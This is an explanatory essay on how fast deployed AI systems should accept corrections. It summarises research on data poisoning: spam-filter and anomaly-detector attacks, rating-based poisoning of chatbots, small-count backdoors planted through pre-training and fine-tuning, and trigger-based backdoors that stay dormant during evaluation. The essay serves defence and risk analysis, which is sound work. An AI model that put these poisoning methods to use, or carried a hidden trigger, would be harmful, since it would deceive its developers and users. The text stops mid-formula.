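# How fast a deployed AI system should accept corrections before correction becomes an attack surface

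## How deployed AI systems are corrected, and why speed has two costs

A deployed AI system is one that people already use, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a spam filter. Developers keep changing these systems after release because people encounter faults that testing missed and attackers keep finding ways around the safeguards. A correction is any change meant to fix or improve a deployed system's behaviour. It may alter the model, its instructions, the filters around it or the ordinary software it runs in. A correction channel is a route by which corrections reach the system, such as the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer or the automatic update on a laptop.

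A correction's hold time is the delay between when it arrives and when it takes effect. A long hold lets a known fault keep doing harm, but a short one leaves people little time to notice that the correction itself is bad. A bad correction might come from an attacker, or from honest users whose ratings make the system's behavior worse, as probably happened to ChatGPT in April 2025.

System administrators have faced much the same dilemma for decades with security patches, the updates that close holes in software. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) describes the two risks. An administrator who patches too soon may install a broken patch, and one who patches too late may suffer a break-in through a publicly known hole. The dilemma is more complicated for AI systems because many of them learn from what strangers send in.

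### Training and poisoning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts these weights. Most training happens before release, in a stage called pre-training, which uses an enormous body of text. Most corrections happen in a later stage, called post-training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, each response gets a score called a reward signal, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct,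 helpful and safe and whether users like them. How much each signal counts shapes how the finished model behaves, so anyone who can influence one of the signals has some influence over the model.

In poisoning, an attacker abuses that influence by submitting false or crafted corrections so that the system learns what the attacker wants. A survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), describes attacks ranging from label flipping to backdoors. Label flipping gives training examples the wrong label, such as marking junk mail as legitimate, and worsens the system's performance overall. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance intact and produces unwanted behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a sentence, a style of writing or a faint pattern in an image.

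Backdoors make bad corrections hard to catch by testing. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) contrasts them with a systematic political slant, which evaluators can find by asking a model enough political questions. A backdoor can stay dormant throughout an evaluation and become active only once the model is in use.

An attack can succeed even when the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is very low. Banerjee and Aarne cite research from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which 250 malicious documents, a tiny fraction of a large dataset, were enough to put a backdoor into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Those documents were in the pre-training data, much of which comes from the public internet. Post-training data is mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne think an attacker would usually need an insider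 to reach it. They make an exception for systems that keep learning from their users, because outsiders could gradually shift a model through its rating buttons without breaking into anything. They present this as a possibility and cite no case of it.

### Five correction channels

**User ratings.** Almost anyone with a consumer account can submit ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Business customers' data is excluded unless they opt in. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates one of Claude's replies. Ratings take effect slowly because the developer must first train a new version. GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had five major updates in roughly its first year. Before release, each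 candidate version must also pass a series of gates, which are tests or human approvals that a correction must pass before it takes effect. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on checks by staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The released version then reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who never rated anything.

**Safety filters.** Many products run a second, smaller model beside the main one to screen inputs and outputs. When somebody finds a jailbreak (a way of wording a request that gets past the safeguards), the developer can retrain the filter, which is much cheaper than retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) stated a goal of reinforcing the filters within days to weeks of finding a new jailbreak, depending on its severity. Reports came from the company's own monitoring, from outsiders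 it pays for finding jailbreaks, and from firms that watch public forums and black markets.

Later systems accept corrections faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the security company Sangfor that adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with a few days to a couple of weeks for the manual process. Its material comes from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums, and a human team confirms each new threat before retraining starts. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a filter without that human check. It refreshes its library of known attacks on a schedule the operator sets, such as weekly or monthly, using public datasets that it selects partly by popularity. In effect, anyone who can publish a dataset and get it noticed can submit a correction. In all these systems, a retrained filter applies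 to every conversation it screens, so one bad update can block legitimate requests, or admit harmful ones, across a whole product.

The **system prompt** is a block of instructions that the model reads at the start of every conversation. In the developer's own apps, only the developer's staff can edit it. Changing it requires no training, so a change can apply from the next conversation, which is much faster than retraining. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's prompt covers Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, and that updates to it do not apply to the interface through which other companies build on the model. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to contain the faulty update. The full rollback to an earlier version of the model began on the Monday and took about 24 hours.

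**Saved memories.** A user can tell an assistant to remember something or correct what it has remembered, and the change shapes that user's later conversations. This requires no retraining, though OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that updates can take time to propagate. Each accepted correction affects only one account. But depending on the plan and settings, ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, where other people write much of the content.

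**Software updates.** The program around the model changes too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, downloads updates in the background and switches to them the next time the user starts it. Anthropic offers two release channels. "Latest", the default, delivers each version as soon as it is released. "Stable" delivers a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions, which are changes that break existing features. The stable channel therefore has a built-in hold time, during which people on the latest channel find many of the faults. Cooldowns, the fixed waits that some developers apply to new versions of other people's software packages, use the same idea. Anthropic also signs its releases so that a machine can check where a file came from, but a signature doesn't show whether the release works well, and a faulty release goes to every machine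 on the channel just as a good one does.

The worst channel would be open to strangers, quick to take effect and wide in scope. None of the five channels quite has all three properties. Ratings are open and wide but slow. Memories are quick and fairly open but narrow. System prompts and software updates are quick and wide, and are protected by how few people can submit a change. Safety filters come closest, since outsiders supply much of the material and the fastest turnaround is now under a day.

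### A cost model for the hold time

Beattie and colleagues advised installing a security patch when two risk curves cross. The risk that the patch will turn out to be bad falls over time, as other people install it and report any problems. The risk of a break-in rises, as attackers acquire the tools to exploit the hole. The model below is a similar illustration with invented numbers. It adds the two costs, finds the lowest total, and allows for a correction that someone has deliberately made bad.

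Suppose an operator holds a correction for *T* hours. The unfixed fault does harm *h* per hour, so the wait costs *hT*. With probability *p* the correction is malicious, and if a malicious correction takes effect the loss is *L*. During the hold somebody examines the correction, and if it is malicious they discover this at a constant rate *λ* per hour. The mean detection time is then 1/*λ*, and the chance that a malicious correction is still undetected after *T* hours is exp(−*λT*). The expected cost is:

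C(*T*) = *hT* + *pL*·exp(−*λT*)

Each further hour of waiting costs *h*. It also saves something, namely the chance of catching a bad correction in that hour times the loss avoided, and this comes to *λpL*·exp(−*λT*). Waiting pays for as long as the saving is larger than *h*. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

*h* = *λpL*·exp(−*λT*)

Solving for *T* gives the best hold time:

*T*\* = (1/*λ*)·ln(*λpL*/*h*)

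This is a minimum because the saving shrinks steadily as *T* grows. If *λpL* is no larger than *h*, even the first hour of holding loses at least as much as it saves, and the best hold is zero.

If detection takes 12 hours on average, one correction in a thousand is malicious (*p* = 0.001), the loss *L* is 1,000,000 and the fault costs *h* = 10 an hour, then *λpL* is about 83. That is about 8.3 times *h*, so the best hold is 12 × ln(8.3), or about 25 hours. This hold reduces the expected cost from 1,000 to 374, while a hold of a full week would raise it to 1,680. If the fault costs 100 an hour instead of 10, *h* is larger than *λpL* and the correction should go out immediately.

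The table varies the inputs, with *L* at 1,000,000 throughout.

| Harm per hour (*h*) | Chance of malice (*p*) | Mean detection time | Best hold | Malicious corrections that get through | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 12 hours | 25 hours | 12% | 374 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 12 hours | none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 12 hours | 25 hours | 12% | 3,744 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 hour | 4.6 hours | 1% | 56 |
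| 10 | 0.001 | 50 hours | 35 hours | 50% | 847 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 100 hours | none | 100% | 1,000 |

The first two rows support treating urgent fixes differently. When a fault does ten times the harm, its correction should be held for less time, and here it should not be held at all. Most organisations accept this in some form and keep a fast lane, an exemption that lets urgent corrections skip the normal hold time or gate.

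But the same two rows show that if an attacker persuades the operator that a malicious correction fixes a fault costing 100 an hour, the hold disappears and the chance of getting through rises from 12% to 100%. An attacker who knows about the fast lane will therefore try to use it, and malicious corrections will be more common among urgent-looking corrections than among corrections in general. The calculation that justified the fast lane assumed that *p* was one in a thousand, which is no longer true there. In the third row *p* is one in a hundred, and the best hold is 25 hours again, because a tenfold rise in the chance of malice exactly cancels a tenfold rise in urgency. An operator who sets a hold for urgent fixes therefore has to use the share of bad corrections among those presented as urgent, which is harder to know than the overall share.

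### Who is looking during the hold

All of this assumes that someone examines the correction while it waits. If nobody does, *λ* is zero, and the hold prolongs the fault without catching anything. In the table, raising the mean detection time from 12 hours to 50 lengthens the best hold, but at 100 hours the best hold drops to zero because reviewers catch too little per hour to justify waiting. Better scrutiny does more good than a longer wait. With a mean detection time of one hour, a hold of under five hours is enough to stop 99% of malicious corrections.

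Delaying an update often works only because other users have already installed it and are looking for problems. Beattie and colleagues concede in a footnote that if everyone followed their advice to delay, it "would become much less effective".

The constant detection rate is also a simplification, and data from Beattie and colleagues show how far off it can be. They examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Of these, 112 had a patch, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, about 18%. The median time until a warning appeared was 17.5 days, but the mean was 64.2 days and the longest was 500. A constant rate with that mean would give a median of about 44 days. People found many bad patches quickly and a few very late, so after the first weeks each further day of waiting caught fewer than the formula predicts. Beattie and colleagues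 saw bends in the curve at 10 and 30 days and recommended patching at one or the other. Two decades on, *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023), a study of administrators' online forums, still cited the finding that most patch faults emerge within 30 days as a justification for waiting.

These mistakes were accidental, but the same algebra applies if *p* is the chance of a faulty correction and *L* is the damage it does. Deliberate attacks are likely to be harder to detect, because an attacker who plants a backdoor is trying to make it one of the cases that take 500 days to find.

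The best hold depends on the ratio of *L* to *h*. If a correction reaches twice as many people, both may double, which leaves the hold unchanged. But if a fault affects a few users and the fix goes to everyone, *L* grows and *h* doesn't, so the ratio rises. An operator can lower *L* directly. A quick rollback limits how long a bad correction runs. A staged rollout, which releases a change to a small group first (the canary) and widens only if nothing goes wrong, limits how many people a bad correction reaches before someone notices. Either one justifies a shorter hold.

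## Spam filters and anomaly detectors that retrain on live traffic

Spam filters learned from strangers' messages long before chatbots did. Spammers keep changing their wording, so a filter that never retrains gets steadily worse. The obvious training data is newly arrived mail, much of which spammers wrote. Intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for signs of a break-in, have the same weakness, because anyone who can send traffic to the network can add to the training data. Much of the early research on poisoning concerns these two kinds of system, some of which are simple enough that researchers could calculate the harm from fast retraining.

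### The attack on SpamBayes

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. To judge a new message, it combines the scores of the most indicative words into a number between 0 and 1. By default, mail scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, mail above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

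Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that retrains its spam filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can send mail but has no other access to the training data. They assumed that the attacker's messages are always correctly labelled as spam in training, so the attack involves no false reports. The messages contain enormous numbers of ordinary words. After retraining, the filter treats those words as evidence of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail that uses them.

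About 100 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or 1%, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would be better off without the filter at that point. The attack messages used a word list based on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because the attack messages were very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, these messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original training set, so the attacker supplied about 86% of the words.

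A second version of the attack was meant to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker has to guess some of the words the message will contain. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the target messages.

Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, trains the filter with and without each candidate message, then compares the two versions on a sample of mail the organisation already holds. If the candidate makes the filter much worse, the defence excludes it from the training data. In their experiment the sample had 50 messages, and each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message and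 rejected no ordinary spam. The experiment was small, with only 120 ordinary spam messages, and the method relies on a clean comparison sample. But it mainly requires computing time and adds little delay to corrections.

The gate failed completely against the attack on a single message, because that attack harms the filtering of an email that hasn't arrived yet and so doesn't worsen the filter's results on the sample. A backdoor would get past the gate in the same way.

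### Gmail and Tay

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes groups of advanced spammers reporting large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam", so that the filter would learn to let it through. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt changed the filter, so his account is good evidence that attackers use this channel, but not of how often they succeed.

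Bursztein recommends three defences. An operator should stop any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, for instance by capping each user's contribution or giving less weight to each further report from the same user. Before switching to a newly trained filter, the operator should run it beside the current one on the same traffic and see how many verdicts change. The new filter should also have to pass a "golden" test set, a curated collection of known attacks and normal messages.

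Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and addresses have encouraged a black market in both, since an attacker with more accounts can get around the limits. A cap therefore makes an attack more expensive but can't prevent it.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a much more famous case, but we can learn little from it about safe retraining speeds, because Microsoft's public statements don't establish that Tay retrained on users' messages before its account was suspended. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised for Tay's offensive tweets and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability but, as PCWorld pointed out, didn't explain how the attack worked. A program can repeat a phrase on request without learning anything, but many people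 believe that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that Tay learned the phrases it repeated. Microsoft encouraged that belief by writing on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Tay does show that strangers will organise to misuse a new chatbot within a day.

### Why forgetting makes an attack cheaper

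Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. It represents each request to a web server as a point in space, with similar requests close together, and keeps a running average of the points it has accepted. If a new point lies within a fixed radius of the average, the detector accepts it as normal and updates the average. Otherwise, it raises an alarm and leaves the point out of training.

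Suppose an attacker wants to send a malicious request that lies *D* radii outside the boundary. Sending it immediately would raise an alarm, so the attacker can first send points that the detector accepts and that move the average towards that request. The most effective points lie at the edge of the accepted region, one radius from the current average.

Take a detector that starts with *n* points and keeps its whole history. The first attack point becomes one of *n* + 1 points, so it moves the average by 1/(*n* + 1) of a radius. The second is one of *n* + 2 and moves it slightly less. After *i* attack points, the total movement in radii is:

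1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≈ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

To find how many points the attacker needs, set this equal to *D* and solve for *i*:

*i* ≈ *n*(e^*D* − 1)

The number grows exponentially with the distance because the attacker's earlier points become part of the history too, and each new point has to outweigh them.

Now suppose the detector forgets. Each time it accepts a point it discards an old one, so the average always rests on *n* points. Every attack point then moves the average by 1/*n* of a radius, however many came before it. After *i* points the average has moved *i*/*n* radii, and the attacker needs:

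*i* = *nD*

With *n* = 1,000 and *D* = 3, the attacker needs about 19,000 points against the detector that keeps all its data and 3,000 against the one that discards old points. Shortening the memory to 100 points reduces the second number to 300, so the attack takes fewer points when the detector discards data sooner.

Both formulas assume a fixed radius and an attacker who supplies every point during the attack and knows the detector's current state. The second formula is exact if the detector makes room by removing a point's worth of weight at the current average, and it holds on average if the detector removes a random point. Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that discards the point most similar to the new one, which they had expected to be harder to attack. The average still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and in data with many dimensions it moved faster than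 with the simpler rule.

The exponential formula protects less in practice than the example suggests. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in an earlier version of the same paper, measured 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, and all of them lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At 0.18 radii, with *n* = 1,000, the attacker needs 197 points against a full history and 180 against a limited one. A full history is a strong defence against requests that look nothing like normal traffic, but these attacks already looked fairly normal.

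### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

On a real network, ordinary users keep sending requests during the attack, and their points pull the average back. Let *ν* be the poisoning rate. When the average has moved *D* radii from where it started, an attack point pushes it a further 1/*n* radii out, while a normal point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The movement stops when the two effects balance:

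*ν* = (1 − *ν*)*D*, so *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the average by at most about 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The attacker needs 75% of the traffic to move it three radii.

| Distance to target (radii) | Points needed, full history | Points needed, last 1,000 kept | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 200 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 50% |
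| 3 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,000 | 5,000 | 83% |

The two middle columns apply to an attacker who supplies all the traffic. The last column applies to one who supplies a constant share of it, for as long as necessary, against a detector with a limited memory.

The length of the memory, *n*, doesn't appear in the formula for the limit and affects only how soon the attacker reaches it. An operator who can keep the attacker's share low can therefore let the detector adapt fairly quickly. However, the formula gives an average, and the detector's position varies more with a short memory, so an attacker might briefly get further by luck.

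In the 2010 experiments, the 20 kinds of attack needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated one that the formula predicted would need 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. They thought that generating this much traffic would be too expensive on a very popular site. A small site has less protection, since the same number of requests makes up a larger share of its traffic.

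Retraining more often can have the same effect as running a smaller site, because each batch contains less honest data. Suppose a filter normally receives 10,000 honest reports a week, spread evenly, and an attacker sends 1,000 false ones within a single hour. The false reports make up 9% of a weekly batch, 41% of a daily one and 94% of an hourly one. A cap on each user's contribution should therefore apply to every batch as well as to the long-run total.

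The formula for the limit also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal traffic. As the average moves, some ordinary requests fall outside the radius, where they cause false alarms and no longer pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-alarm rate and, if it passes a threshold, returning the detector to a safe earlier state and switching learning off for a while. With a poisoning rate of 5% and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the furthest an attacker can move the average rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. They suggest holding new data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it, so that there is enough data to measure the false-alarm rate reliably. On a busy network, they expected a shorter hold to be enough.

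### Learning from corrupted feedback

More recent theory covers systems that learn from ratings, clicks and comparisons. In a standard setup, the system makes a choice in each of *T* rounds and receives a noisy score. Its "regret" is the total score it loses by not making the best choice every time. An adversary can alter the scores by a total of at most *C*, called the corruption budget. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) uses a budget like this to model fake users whose clicks distort a ranking.

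*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) traces how the guarantees improved. In 2018 Lykouris and colleagues proved a bound in which the corruption multiplied the cost of learning. A year later Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication with an addition. By 2022 researchers had reached the best possible bound for a common type of problem, in which the score depends linearly on *d* features of each choice:

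regret ≈ *d*√*T* + *dC*

This leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term is the loss from learning with honest feedback, and the second is the loss the adversary can add. With a million rounds and ten features, the first term is 10,000. An adversary who alters 1,000 scores (0.1% of them) by one point each adds another 10,000. That doubles the total loss, but the average per round is still small. If the adversary corrupts a constant share of all feedback, *C* grows in proportion to *T*, and the average loss per round never falls to zero.

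To get this guarantee, the system usually has to know *C* in advance. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) assumes this explicitly. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains that if a system doesn't know *C* and its regret on clean data is at most *R*, an adversary with a budget of roughly *R*/*d* can make its regret grow in proportion to *T*, so that it keeps losing at a steady rate. In the example above, *R*/*d* is about 1,000. Less corruption is therefore needed to ruin a system that does better on honest data. An operator can overestimate *C* to be safe, but this weakens the guarantee. In practice someone has to guess how much effort an attacker will make, just as the cost model for hold times required a guess about how many corrections are malicious.

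*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) extends these ideas to systems that learn from people's comparisons between two outcomes. The adversary can flip at most *C* of the answers. The system concentrates on its worst results instead of its average, which makes it more vulnerable. In the paper's bound, concentrating on the worst 5% multiplies the ordinary loss from learning by about 4.5 and the damage from flipped answers by 20. To reduce the damage, the method weights comparisons according to how uncertain the system is about them. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this did consistently better than a robust method without the weights.

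The budget model treats corruption as a limited quantity, but an attacker can also try to make the corruption look like a real change in the world. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied models that learn from successive batches of data, where each update tries to fit the new batch while staying close to the previous model. They proved that if an attacker poisons a constant proportion of the batches and shifts the data in a consistent direction, no method of this kind guarantees that the model will settle on the right answer. The poisoned batches are statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate change. This is consistent with Kloft and Laskov's result, in which the detector also doesn't return to the right place while the attack continues, but stays within a known distance of it because it rejects any point outside the radius.

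Rare attacks are easier to handle. Hu and Duan's defence compares the two most recent updates and looks for an unusual jump. It can't identify which of the two batches caused a jump, so it discards both and restores the model from before them. Hu and Duan proved that, for a simplified linear model, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to *K*²/*T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned batches and *T* is the total. When they split a set of images into 100 batches and poisoned 10 at random, the method detected every attack.

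During the image test, the model's accuracy stayed "deceptively stable" under attack, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed the attacks. Any gate that relies on a single accuracy score has this problem, including a golden test set if the operator looks only at the total. Bursztein's advice to compare the new filter's verdicts with the old one's might reveal more, since many individual verdicts can change without much change in the total score.

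Keeping old data doesn't always help. Some systems store some of their past examples and retrain on them at every update to avoid forgetting what they learned. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one mislabelled example in this store does damage again at every later update. Hu and Duan found that a system with a clean store, which the attacks couldn't reach because they affected only new data, resisted occasional attacks better than a common alternative without a store, but did significantly worse when attacks were frequent. Operators who keep old examples for protection therefore need a way to remove bad ones later.

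### The cost of adapting slowly

A serious objection to long memories and hold times is that a detector that adapts slowly might miss new attacks as intruders change their methods. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways of keeping up, including retraining from scratch on each new batch, adjusting the existing model gradually, and combining models that hold old and new knowledge. Kloft and Laskov also call the exponential protection of a full history "not quite useful" in practice, because a detector that keeps all its past data can hardly adjust when normal traffic changes. They compromise on a long but limited memory.

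How much the objection matters depends on what the system learns. Kloft and Laskov's detector learns what normal traffic looks like, so it will flag a new attack that looks different from normal traffic even if the detector's training data is months old. A detector that retrains slowly typically errs by raising false alarms about new legitimate traffic, for instance after a website adds a feature. The operator will notice these, unlike missed attacks, but they still do harm because an operator who gets too many may turn the detector off.

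In 2017, when the price of bitcoin soared, people began abusing Google's cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. Bursztein says that Google hadn't foreseen the scale of the problem. Its anomaly detector still detected the mining, because a machine's pattern of resource use changes sharply when it starts to mine.

The objection to delaying retraining is stronger for spam filters, which learn from examples of spam as well as legitimate mail. A new campaign can get through until somebody reports it and the filter retrains, so each day of delay lets in more spam. Tests such as Reject On Negative Impact help because they add little delay. An operator can also avoid relying on one filter. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a spammer who skews one part still has to get past the others. The part that learns from user reports can then wait a day for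 its checks while the other parts deal with new spam.

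## User ratings that change a language model for everyone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could teach a language model false facts and bad habits through the rating buttons under a chatbot's answers. Such an attack seems difficult because a user can only mark an answer as good or bad, and the developer mixes each rating with many other people's. Researchers have also often described this kind of training as changing a model's tone while leaving its knowledge alone. A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

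### One user and two hundred ratings

The attacker in these experiments chooses what to ask and how to rate the reply. The model writes every reply, so the attacker can't put their own text into the training data. Instead, the attacker asks questions that sometimes lead the model to give the unwanted answer, then rates that answer highly.

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and Hillel and colleagues checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. The main training method, KTO, trains the model directly on single up or down ratings. A typical training set contained 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 (10%) were poisoned, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users. At one rating a minute, a person would need a little over three hours to submit the 200 poisoned ratings.

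One experiment used an invented animal called a "wag". The model chose the false description of it in 5% of two-option questions before training and 65% afterwards. On a similar test, the share of questions in which the model chose false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, rose from 34% to about 81%. The third target was code that doesn't check whether it is connected to the genuine website. After training, the model chose this insecure version in 53% of two-option tests and wrote it in 60% of its solutions to open-ended coding tasks.

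The coding result is the most worrying, because the model wrote insecure code in ordinary use, where it would do harm. The false facts mostly didn't carry over to ordinary use. The model went back to its old answers when asked an open question about wags or the stock market, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

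The effect also depended heavily on the training method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. With the same poison about the invented animal, the effect was only about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%.

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed throughout. A check that relied on such tests would have passed the poisoned model.

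### How closely this matches a real product

The experiments assume a provider with almost no defences. All the poisoned ratings reach training, one account can supply 200 of them, and the model trains on the ratings directly. OpenAI combines several reward signals, so a false answer that gets good ratings could still score badly for correctness. That protection is incomplete, since honest ratings probably helped spoil ChatGPT's April 2025 update.

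The experiments also make the attack easier by taking their ordinary ratings from a general dataset, where hardly anyone contradicts the attacker about the chosen subject. In a popular product, many people ask about the stock market and some would vote down an invented crash, but few would correct a false claim about an obscure company.

Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial providers may have safeguards that outsiders can't assess. They tested only whether GPT-5 would produce the unwanted answer when led towards it, which it did 43% of the time, and they didn't retrain it. The experiments are good evidence that ratings can change more than tone in a small model, but they don't show how likely an attack on ChatGPT would be to succeed.

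### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings and much less on the number of ordinary ones, so 200 false ratings might still have an effect among the millions that a large product collects.

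Much larger experiments show the same pattern. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the 250-document finding that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

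Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning as in pre-training, which matters here because many corrections reach a model through fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests and added poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

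This is very different from Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector, where every normal request pulled the average back and the attacker's share of the traffic set a firm limit. Most ordinary examples have nothing to do with the trigger, so even a million ratings of recipes and essays don't train a model to change what it does when the trigger appears. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results.

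Suppose a provider allows no source to supply more than 0.1% of a training set, and 200 poisoned ratings are enough for an attack:

| Ratings in the training set | Most that one source may supply | Share that 200 ratings make up |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.02% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.002% |

The limit stops a single source from carrying out the attack on the two smaller sets but not on the two larger ones. It gets weaker as the product becomes more popular. A limit set as a fixed number of ratings doesn't have this problem.

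The result also removes one benefit of retraining slowly, that false reports make up a smaller share of a larger batch. If the number of poisoned ratings matters rather than their share, 200 of them do about as much damage in a monthly batch as in an hourly one. Waiting then helps only if someone examines the data in the meantime. A company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does with its coding model Composer, has little time to examine it.

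The number may not hold for every attack. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and the backdoors planted during pre-training didn't survive post-training. For preference data, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need a large number of them.

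### Clean data that makes poison work

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the name Michael appeared, and never otherwise.

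This experiment relies on a model's known ability to pass a trait to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated data, but a simple image classifier showed the same effect without relying on that ability. Clarke and colleagues labelled 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 as "7" and put a white patch in the corner of each. The classifier then misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, it misread 60.5% of those patched digits as 7.

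Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). The training data gives no way to tell which of them goes with the strange behaviour, and training tends to attach it to the task, because the task is a much more prominent feature of the example. Clean examples of the same task rule this out, which leaves the trigger. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the trait that appears when a later conversation contains the trigger:

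*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q·n*꜀))

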